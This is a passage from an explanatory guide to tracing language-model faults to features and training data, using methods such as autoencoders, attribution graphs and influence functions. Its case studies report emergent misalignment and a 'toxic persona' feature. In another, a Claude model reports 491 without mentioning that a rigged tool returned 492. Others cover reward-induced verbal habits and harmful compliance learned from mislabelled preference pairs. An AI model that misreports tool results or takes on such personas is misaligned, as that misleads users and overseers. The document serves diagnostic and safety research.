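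This explains how training on bad car-repair advice could affect an answer about money. If the network already represents a type of character who gives harmful advice, strengthening that representation is one way to fit the bad examples, and doing so also affects answers on other subjects. Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by adding the toxic-persona direction to the original model. The model's loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. They still consider it unclear how fine-tuning activates the feature.

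The feature also gave an early warning. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples, its activation rose with as little as 5% incorrect data, but answers to the 44 questions showed misalignment only at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code.

There is good evidence that the feature causes the fault, but the feature doesn't account for all of it. OpenAI reports that subtracting the feature almost completely suppressed the fault in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. It also calls steering a "blunt instrument", because steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes makes answers incoherent or cuts them short. The feature was not very active in models fine-tuned on answers written by people, though some of these models also showed mild misalignment.

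Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They already knew the fault, could reproduce it easily and had questions that revealed it. The fine-tuning was also brief, so the two models were similar enough for one autoencoder to work on both. Part of the search worked without the 44 questions. When they instead ranked features by how much they increased on the fine-tuning examples, the toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features were still among the first 100.

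The original ranking considered only features that had become more active, which can miss something a failing model has stopped doing. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on features that had become less active. The one with the largest drop, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona", is normally strongest at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Adding it back reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in all the fine-tuned models, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent. Subtracting features like this one from the original model had only a limited ability to make it malicious, so they seem to protect against the fault more than they control it.

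### Compare good and bad answers from one model

Often there is no earlier, fault-free version of a model to compare with. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, also in December 2025, describe a method that needs only the faulty model, provided that it gives both good and bad answers to the same prompt. They collect one of each for every prompt and calculate every feature's attribution for both. They then subtract the good answer's attribution from the bad one's and average the difference over the prompt's tokens and over all the pairs.

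Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations at its tokens are identical and only the gradients differ. The difference in attribution at one token is therefore

−((g_bad − g_good)·d)((a − ā)·d)

A feature scores high if it is unusually active on the prompt and pushes the model towards the bad answer over the good one. If a feature makes both answers more likely by the same amount, for example by helping the model write grammatical English, the two effects cancel out.

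The researchers tried this on two faults. In the first, a model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. In the second, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first fault and 148 for the second. In each case they took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution and tested them by steering, subtracting each feature in the faulty model and adding it to a separate, well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the answers for the first fault.

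For comparison, they also tested the 100 features whose activation differed most between the faulty and well-behaved models. In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that could cause or reduce the fault, and its features had a larger effect on average.

This makes sense because fine-tuning can strengthen a feature that has little to do with the fault. Suppose it raises feature A by 5 and feature B by 1. Each unit of A adds 0.02 to the logarithm of the bad answer's probability, and each unit of B adds 0.6. A ranks first by change in activation, but it contributes only 0.1, compared with 0.6 for B. The June study had already shown signs of this problem, with the toxic persona ranking only tenth by increase in activation and another of the ten strongest features ranking 573rd. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse after broader training,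 which changes more features that are irrelevant to any one fault.

The same feature ranked first by attribution for both faults. It is most active on heated political argument, and steering with it produces aggressive, extreme language, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. An engineer who treated the faults as separate problems might not have looked for a shared cause.

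Steering shows that a feature can produce a fault when someone forces it to be active at every token. Attribution adds evidence that the feature was active and influential when the fault occurred naturally. Together they are more convincing than either alone. However, both results come from OpenAI's own research, and nobody outside the company can repeat them on the same models.

### What each method needs

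All these methods need access to activations, and all but the plain comparison of two models need a way to change them or to calculate gradients. The costs differ greatly:

| Method | What the engineer needs | Work for each prompt | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | A similar prompt that works | Two runs, plus one for each part tested | Backup parts and anything the two prompts share |
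| Ablation | A baseline value | One run, plus one for each part tested | Backup parts |
| Gradient attribution | Gradients, and an autoencoder if the units are features | One forward and one backward calculation for each answer, covering all features | Effects that level off and features that act together |
| Comparison of two models | A healthy version, and an autoencoder that suits both | One run of each model, covering all features | Features that matter but changed little |
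| Steering | A feature's direction and a way to grade answers | Many answers for each feature and strength | Side effects the grader doesn't look for |

Training the autoencoder is a lot of extra work, but an engineer has to do it only once for each layer she studies. For some open-weight models she can skip it, because researchers have published trained autoencoders, such as Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma models and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1.

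If the clinic uses one of these models, its engineer could collect pairs of "urgent" and "routine" answers to the same messages and use attribution to choose perhaps 100 features. She could then set each one in turn to its average value and measure the failure rate directly, which takes 100 runs per message. She could repeat the test on messages she hadn't used to choose the features, with randomly chosen features as a control. If the failure rate falls only when she changes the attribution-selected features, she knows which features to examine, even though she may not yet know what they represent.

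## Read what the network is computing

The clinic's engineer may now have a short list of features that make the model label chest pain "routine", but she doesn't know what those features represent, what activates them or how they lead to the label. A programmer who has found the faulty statement can read it. Researchers at Anthropic have published two methods that let an engineer do something similar with a network. Attribution graphs (March 2025) trace the steps from a prompt to one output token. Natural language autoencoders (May 2026) turn the activations at one token into a few lines of English.

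### Build a more readable copy of the model

Most language models alternate attention layers with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which transform the numbers at each token separately. Many neurons in the MLP layers respond to several unrelated things, so a diagram of which neuron affects which would be very hard to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the neurons with features.

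To do this, they train a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds its own input, a transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output, so the prediction can replace the layer's real output. "Cross-layer" means that a feature taking its input at layer 5 can contribute to the predicted outputs of layer 5 and every later MLP layer. Training minimises the squared difference between the real and predicted outputs, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

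Swapping the original model's MLP layers for the transcoder produces a "replacement model", which is an imperfect copy of the original. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7% for Haiku and 11.5% for a small 18-layer model. The best replacement for the small model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, although the test left out tokens that were easy for the original to predict.

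These errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers make a corrected copy for each prompt they study. They run the original model, record the difference between its output and the transcoder's at each layer and token, and add that difference back as a fixed "error" term. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

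### Draw the graph for one token

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms. The graph has a node for each of these and for the likeliest output tokens, and an arrow for each contribution:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) introduces the method with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Suppose that a "say Austin" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.2 from an error term. These inputs add up to 3, so the feature's activation is 3 if that is above its threshold.

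Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the unimportant ones. It ignores the signs and converts the contributions to each node into shares. Here the sizes add up to 3.4, so "Texas" has a share of 59%, "say a capital" 35% and the error term 6%. If "Dallas" has an 80% share of the input to "Texas", its influence on "say Austin" along that path is 0.8 × 59%, or 47%. To cover paths of every length, the program puts the one-step shares in a matrix A and calculates

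B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers the two-step paths, A³ the three-step paths, and so on. It then keeps the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduce the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

The researchers label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. In the Dallas graph, one path runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and another goes directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so they then check it against the original model. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

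### Why Haiku named the wrong paper

When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one. They wanted to know why it hadn't given the same reply for Karpathy.

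They had already studied the mechanism on simpler questions. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it had no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. Features that respond to any chat activate the group, so Haiku declines to answer by default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, the basketball player, "known answer" features suppressed the group and Haiku answered correctly. The researchers then activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

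Several of the "known answer" features were also active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for Jordan. His name was apparently familiar enough to activate them, which suppressed the default reply even though Haiku could not recall a paper he had written. Avižienis and colleagues would call the active "known answer" features the error and the false citation the failure. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku declined to answer.

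An engineer can use this explanation to predict false answers about other people whose names the model recognises but about whose work it has learned little, and she can check the prediction with ordinary questions. The explanation is incomplete, though. The researchers had to change the features by much more than their natural activations to get these effects, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

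### How often a graph helps

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Each graph explains only one token, so an engineer has to choose the token where the answer went wrong. This is easy for the clinic's one-word label but hard for a long answer that goes wrong gradually.

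Reading a graph is also slow. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues write that the graphs take "considerable time and effort" to understand. They tried to group the features automatically, but no method was good enough.

The labels can be wrong too. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the sum at around 92 and separately works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, which together give 95. (When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1.) The researchers could check their labels for the addition features by plotting each feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The plots showed that they had mislabelled many features when they relied on text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually meant "6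 plus 9". A feature that seems to mean "polite" or "urgent" can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every possible input.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph doesn't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. Given three possible years for the end of the Second World War, Haiku correctly chose option B. The graph traced this choice to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. This could be a serious problem for the clinic's engineer, because her model fails when another sentence comes before the symptom, and sentence order may well affect the answer through attention.

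Other graphs fail because of the error terms. In one test, the researchers asked for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when suppressing those features caused the failure. The researchers found the "can't answer" group by comparing questions about known and unknown people.

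Even a clear graph can misrepresent the original model. When the researchers changed features in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. An engineer should therefore test every important step on the original. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes *circuit-tracer*, a library for doing this on popular open-weight models. It draws the graphs and lets users set features to any value and see how the output changes.

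### Turn an activation into text

Natural language autoencoders avoid the work of labelling features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one, the verbalizer, to turn the activations from one token and one layer into a short description. They train the other, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must contain much of the same information. Both networks learn from the same loss:

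loss = average of ‖h − r‖²

Here h is the list of original activations, r is the rebuilt list, and ‖h − r‖² is the sum of the squared differences between them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

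variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

where m is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that always answers with m scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If answering with m gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the trained reconstructor gives 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the score rose. The researchers now begin by training both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each token, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning starts. To check whether the two networks had developed a private code, they also tried paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their points. These changes lowered the score only slightly,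 so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A score of 0.7 is good evidence that a description as a whole carries information about the activations. It is much weaker evidence that any single sentence is true, because the reconstructor may still do well when one sentence is false. The description may also be mostly about the text the model has read and contain little about how the model will use it.

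### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early training versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. One message that received a Russian answer mentioned vodka. The word did not seem to explain the answer, because the descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before it, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

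They then examined five conversations, in each of which the model had switched to a different language. The language of the coming answer appeared repeatedly in the descriptions long before the model used it, while other foreign languages hardly ever appeared. The model seemed to treat the user as someone whose first language wasn't English. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some fine-tuning examples into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could learn to search English text for slight signs of another language and answer in that language. The researchers later found such mismatched pairs in the training data.

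This is strong support, because they had described the fault before they found it. Retraining the model without those pairs would show whether the pairs caused all of the unwanted switching.

The second fault appeared in a test where a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result, despite instructions to report results accurately. The log shows the discrepancy but not its cause.

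According to the descriptions, the model had already worked out 491 before it called the tool, and it later used that answer instead of the tool's. Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive the user.

The researchers checked this account with an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the "91" features had more influence. The graph supports the explanation of where 491 came from. They based the conclusion about deception on where the word appeared in the descriptions, which is weaker evidence.

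### Invented details and how to read around them

The descriptions contain many false statements. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't include it. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. An engineer can catch misquotes and invented details like these by checking the text, but she can't check a claim about what the model is planning that way.

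Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their general themes and give little weight to details. They trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the company tries to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

Tests on ordinary text support the first two rules. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and true claims recurred at neighbouring tokens more often than false ones. Deleting a true claim from a description tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used for judging individual claims. All these tests used claims about the text the model had read. The rules may work less well for claims about the model's reasoning, which is usually what an engineer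 wants to understand.

The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activations don't contain, and nobody can tell which part of the activations led to a given sentence. A sparse autoencoder is less able to add such content because it only performs a simple calculation on the activations.

An engineer can test a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 ended a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit", and the descriptions had mentioned rabbits before the second line began. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in one of these descriptions, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activations at that point. This changed the rhyme as intended in about half of the attempts, though some of the new lines were odd. The description therefore matched, at least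 in part, something that affected the output.

The method is also limited by the computation it requires. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. For Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The researchers have released trained autoencoders for several open models, so others don't have to repeat the training. In an exercise with a planted fault, these tools raised an automated auditor's success rate from below 3% to between 12% and 15%.

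Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using the descriptions to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with methods that take more work. The clinic's engineer could read the descriptions at the last few tokens of messages the model sorts correctly and messages it sorts wrongly. If "minor complaint" keeps appearing only for the wrongly sorted messages, she could look for the words that trigger it, edit them, and count the failures again.

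## Trace the cause to training data and rewards

Suppose the clinic's engineer confirms that a "minor complaint" feature makes the model sort chest pain as routine. Training produced that feature, so the correctable fault is probably in the training data or the rewards. Anthropic, for instance, traced Claude's language switching to mismatched pairs in the fine-tuning data.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a mostly harmless fault from users' complaints to a reward. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked it to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but the habit didn't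 look alarming at the time.

With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more frequent still, and a second investigation found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, "Nerdy", came with a system prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other settings together produced 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions, so the ratio of the two densities is

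(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as a response in another setting. But a model told to be playful might mention goblins even if nothing went wrong in training, though OpenAI considered the prompt only a partial explanation.

OpenAI then looked at the rewards in its reinforcement learning, using Codex, its programming agent, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. Comparing within a task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, may call for a goblin whatever the reward. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways, so the higher scores may not have been for the words themselves.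 The model would have learned the words anyway, because training makes everything in a high-scoring output more likely.

This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't explain the goblin mentions elsewhere. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the rate rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. If the rate doubled from 2% to 4% with the prompt, for example, it might have doubled from 0.02% to 0.04% without it. We would expect this if the same weights produce the style in both settings.

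The habit could also spread through fine-tuning. Developers reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as fine-tuning examples, so a rewarded mention of a goblin can become part of the text the model learns from next. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and later of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

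OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI based its published diagnosis entirely on counting words, comparing scores and searching text. It does not describe reading activations. It also does not report training a model without the reward, which would have been the most direct test of the root cause. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the company withdrew the personality, but that removed a prompt and left the weights unchanged. The explanation is still convincing because the concentration, the scores and the contaminated data all fit it.

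### Search the training data for matching text

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins because the fault left a distinctive word in the answers. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds longer passages of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, and shows which documents contain them. The tool works for the OLMo models because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has access to all their training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens.

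OLMoTrace uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted by the text that starts there, as a dictionary sorts words. A program can look up a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. The longest match is always next to the place where the phrase would belong. OLMoTrace runs this search from every token of the answer, keeps the matches made up of the rarest words, and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. The main part of the search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

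Liu and colleagues tested speed and relevance, and they warn that a matching document should not be read as a cause of the answer. The model may have learned the matching phrase from hundreds of other documents. To show that one document caused the answer, an engineer would have to retrain the model without it and check whether the answer changes. Exact matching also misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a longer piece of code often kept OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first, because every new name interrupts the match.

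Text search can't help the clinic's engineer much, since her model's bad answer is the single word "routine".

### Estimate the effect of each example

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an output, whatever its wording. The obvious experiment is to leave out one example, train again and see what changes, but a million examples would require a million training runs. An influence function estimates the result from one trained model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, give it in this form:

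f(without the example) − f(now) ≈ (1/N) × q · (H⁻¹g)

- f is the number to explain, such as the loss for the answer "routine".
- N is the number of training examples.
- g is the gradient of the loss on the example in question, with respect to the weights.
- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- q is the gradient of f, also with respect to the weights.

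Dividing H⁻¹g by N gives an estimate of how much each weight would change if the example had been left out of training. Multiplying that by q gives the estimated change in f.

Suppose a model has one weight, its estimate of the clinic's waiting time in minutes. It was trained on ten patients, nine who waited 10 minutes and one who waited 20. If the loss is half the squared difference, training sets the weight to the average, 11. For the patient who waited 20 minutes, g is 11 − 20 = −9. The curvature H is 1, and q is 1 because f is the estimate itself. The formula predicts that removing this patient changes the estimate by (1/10) × 1 × (−9) = −0.9. The actual change is −1, because the average of the other nine is 10. The gap between the predicted and actual changes shrinks as the number of examples grows.

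H measures how strongly the other examples hold the weights in place. Removing one example barely moves a weight where the loss curves steeply, but can move it a long way where the loss is almost flat. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it has 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert.

Researchers therefore approximate it. A method called K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its part of H from two small tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H would have a trillion entries, while the two tables together have 2 million. The crudest method ignores curvature and checks whether g and q point the same way.

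Even with a better approximation of H, the formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, and large networks usually stop before they reach a minimum. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the standard corrections for this also change what the score estimates. The scores therefore need to be checked by retraining.

Dai and colleagues did so with five small language models of about 67 million weights. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they scored about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and left those that contained the pattern out of consideration. From the rest, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences, then retrained with the same starting weights and data order. For every pattern in every model, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word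 frequency. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. For the five patterns common enough to allow the comparison, removing the high-scoring sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern. An engineer who looks only for obvious examples of a fault could miss much of the data that causes it.

That experiment supports the scores for a large group of sentences, but an engineer will usually read only the first few. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without the sentences about a particular pattern or fact, and kept the questions that only the model trained with them got right. They then examined the ten highest-scoring sentences for each question. For the easiest grammatical pattern, up to 86% of these sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both things the fact connects. With a model trained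 on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of them, such as Paris without France. Such sentences may have influenced the model by making "Paris" a more likely answer in general, but an engineer couldn't use them to find where the model learned a false fact.

### A cheaper gradient method

Even with K-FAC, comparing a new answer with a whole pretraining corpus takes a lot of computing resources, because every training example's gradient has one number for each of the model's weights. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers by combining its entries at random. TrackStar also shrinks the components that are large in most gradients, and scales every gradient to the same length so that a few examples with very large gradients don't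 dominate. Each training example's score is the dot product of its compressed gradient and the new answer's.

The researchers applied this to a model with 8 billion weights and its corpus of 365 million passages. At two bytes per number, the full gradients would fill nearly 6 million terabytes. The compressed gradients would fill about 48 terabytes, and they can be stored once and reused for every new question.

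TrackStar estimates which passages push the model most strongly towards a given answer. The model was too large to retrain for each test, so Chang and colleagues instead trained the finished model for one more step on a top-ranked passage and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. By this measure, the passages TrackStar found were more influential than those BM25 found, but BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact. This test measures a passage's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect early in training.

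Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested such methods where they knew the cause. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so only their documents could have taught it the answers. TrackStar and most other gradient methods found fewer than 35% of the right documents. A refined version of K-FAC found 70% when one document taught each fact, but only 45% when 50 did. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the invented names that the questions and documents shared.

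Part of the problem is that the gradient of the usual loss for each token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. Once the model has learned a fact well and p is 0.99, this factor is only 0.01, so the words that taught the fact hardly count. Yu and colleagues used a loss without this factor and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

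### Follow the whole training run

The methods above mostly work from a finished model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead calculates how a small change in each example's weight in the training loss would have affected every later training step and, through those steps, the output. This takes about as much computation as training itself, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). MAGIC's prediction is also narrower, because it keeps the starting weights and data order fixed and predicts how this particular model would have turned out, while other methods predict what would happen on average if someone trained a new model without the data.

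Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random sets of 1% of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, and retraining it each time. The predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.97, while older methods did no better than chance.

The method has so far worked less well on long runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps, many scores grew too large for the computer to represent. After the researchers limited this growth, the scores' correlation with retraining results was only about 0.2. Over stretches of 100 steps, starting from checkpoints of a larger model, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99.

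Even accurate scores for individual blocks of text applied only to the training run that produced them. Changing the random seed, batch size or training algorithm gave an almost unrelated ranking of the same blocks. Patterns for whole kinds of data did carry over between runs. With all the worked examples removed, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of data was removed at random. Engineers who plan to train another model can therefore rely more on a finding about a kind of document than on one about a single document.

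### Trace a fault to preferences and rewards

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a fault that nobody had planted in the open model OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests, but complied about 7% of the time if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". An earlier checkpoint almost always refused with or without the added instruction, so the fault had entered during the last stage of training. In that stage, the model learned from 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

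For each pair, the researchers ran both answers through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the average activations of the worse answer from those of the better one. The difference is the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They calculated the direction from refusing to complying in the same way, then ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched it. They found pairs in which the better answer complied with a harmful request and the worse one refused. GPT-4o had graded the answers.

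They then changed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs and repeated that stage of training. Removing the pairs cut harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their labels cut them by 78%. These results are strong evidence that the labels were a cause, although they come from one model and one fault, and some harmful answers remained. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a less effective gradient method.

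The effects of rewards are harder to trace because the model generates its own examples as it learns. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, gave a small model extra reward for writing a nonsense word, so the cause of the habit was known. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded outputs had reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing as many other outputs had no effect. Gradient methods picked out the relevant training steps four to five times as often as chance. But ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, with no information about the nonsense word, worked about as well. Scores for individual outputs varied between training runs and between samples from the same model.

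An engineer who suspects a reward should therefore begin as OpenAI did, by comparing the scores of outputs with and without the unwanted behaviour.

### Records that make the search possible

All of these methods depend on what the developers saved during training.

| Record | What an engineer needs it for |
|---|---|
| The exact text of each dataset version, with its sources and filters | Searching the data, scoring examples and retraining without some of them |
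| The person, program or model that produced each example and label | Following a fault from one model's outputs into another model's training data |
| Every version of each reward, the prompts it applied to and the scores it gave | Comparing scores for outputs with and without the fault |
| The full text of the outputs used in reinforcement learning | Checking what the model was rewarded for |
| Checkpoints from each stage, with the training algorithm's internal state | Finding the stage that introduced the fault and restarting from just before it |
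| Training code, settings, random seeds and data order | Repeating a run with only one thing changed |

Small omissions in training logs can block an investigation. Nautiyal's logs stored hashes, short codes calculated from the outputs, instead of the outputs themselves. A hash can't be turned back into text, so Nautiyal had to study newly generated outputs rather than the originals.

A dataset's name is an unreliable guide to where its examples came from. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) traced almost all of 1.45 million reinforcement-learning examples to 20 original sources, and found that most of the datasets were variants of the same few. A developer who removes a bad example from one dataset may still train on a copy in another.

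Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo 2 because they needed the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, and knew of no other recent, competitive open models that came with all three. The clinic's engineer would need the same from her model's developer. The developer also needs a list of the data and rewards used to train each model, including models still in training, so it can find every model that may have the same fault.

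## Test whether the explanation is right

The clinic's engineer now suspects that mislabelled training examples produced a "minor complaint" feature, which makes the model sort chest pain as routine. This explanation sounds plausible, but so did AECL's claim that a microswitch had caused the Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton.

### What an explanation has to do

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a network's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

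A claim is falsifiable if a test could show it is wrong. "The feature is involved in the mistake" is hard to refute, because almost any result is consistent with it. The engineer could instead predict that setting the feature to its average value will cut the failure rate on 50 new chest-pain messages from 60% to below 30%, and that doing the same to randomly chosen features will leave it above 50%. If setting the feature to its average only lowers the rate to 55%, she has to change the explanation or give it up.

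A finding is reproducible if it recurs when somebody repeats the analysis, including on inputs unlike the original ones. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates a sentence about a doctor into Spanish using the masculine "el doctor". Researchers find a neuron that causes this translation and is active whenever the text mentions a doctor, which suggests that the model defaults to the masculine for doctors. But if all the doctors in their examples are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could just as well be responding to men, and its role in the translation would not be evidence of bias. The researchers need new examples, such as a female doctor and a male teacher, to tell which of the two the neuron responds to.

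An explanation is predictive if it identifies failures nobody has seen yet. The engineer could search the clinic's old messages for ones that strongly activate the feature, including some that don't mention chest pain, and check whether the model sorts them wrongly. Researchers are only beginning to measure how well a network's internals support such predictions. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition in which entrants examine a model that has solved a difficult maths problem and predict whether it will also solve altered versions. Guessing would be right half the time. In early trials on a model with 8 billion weights, a classifier based on the activations was right 58% of the time, and one based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time.

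### How an explanation can fail

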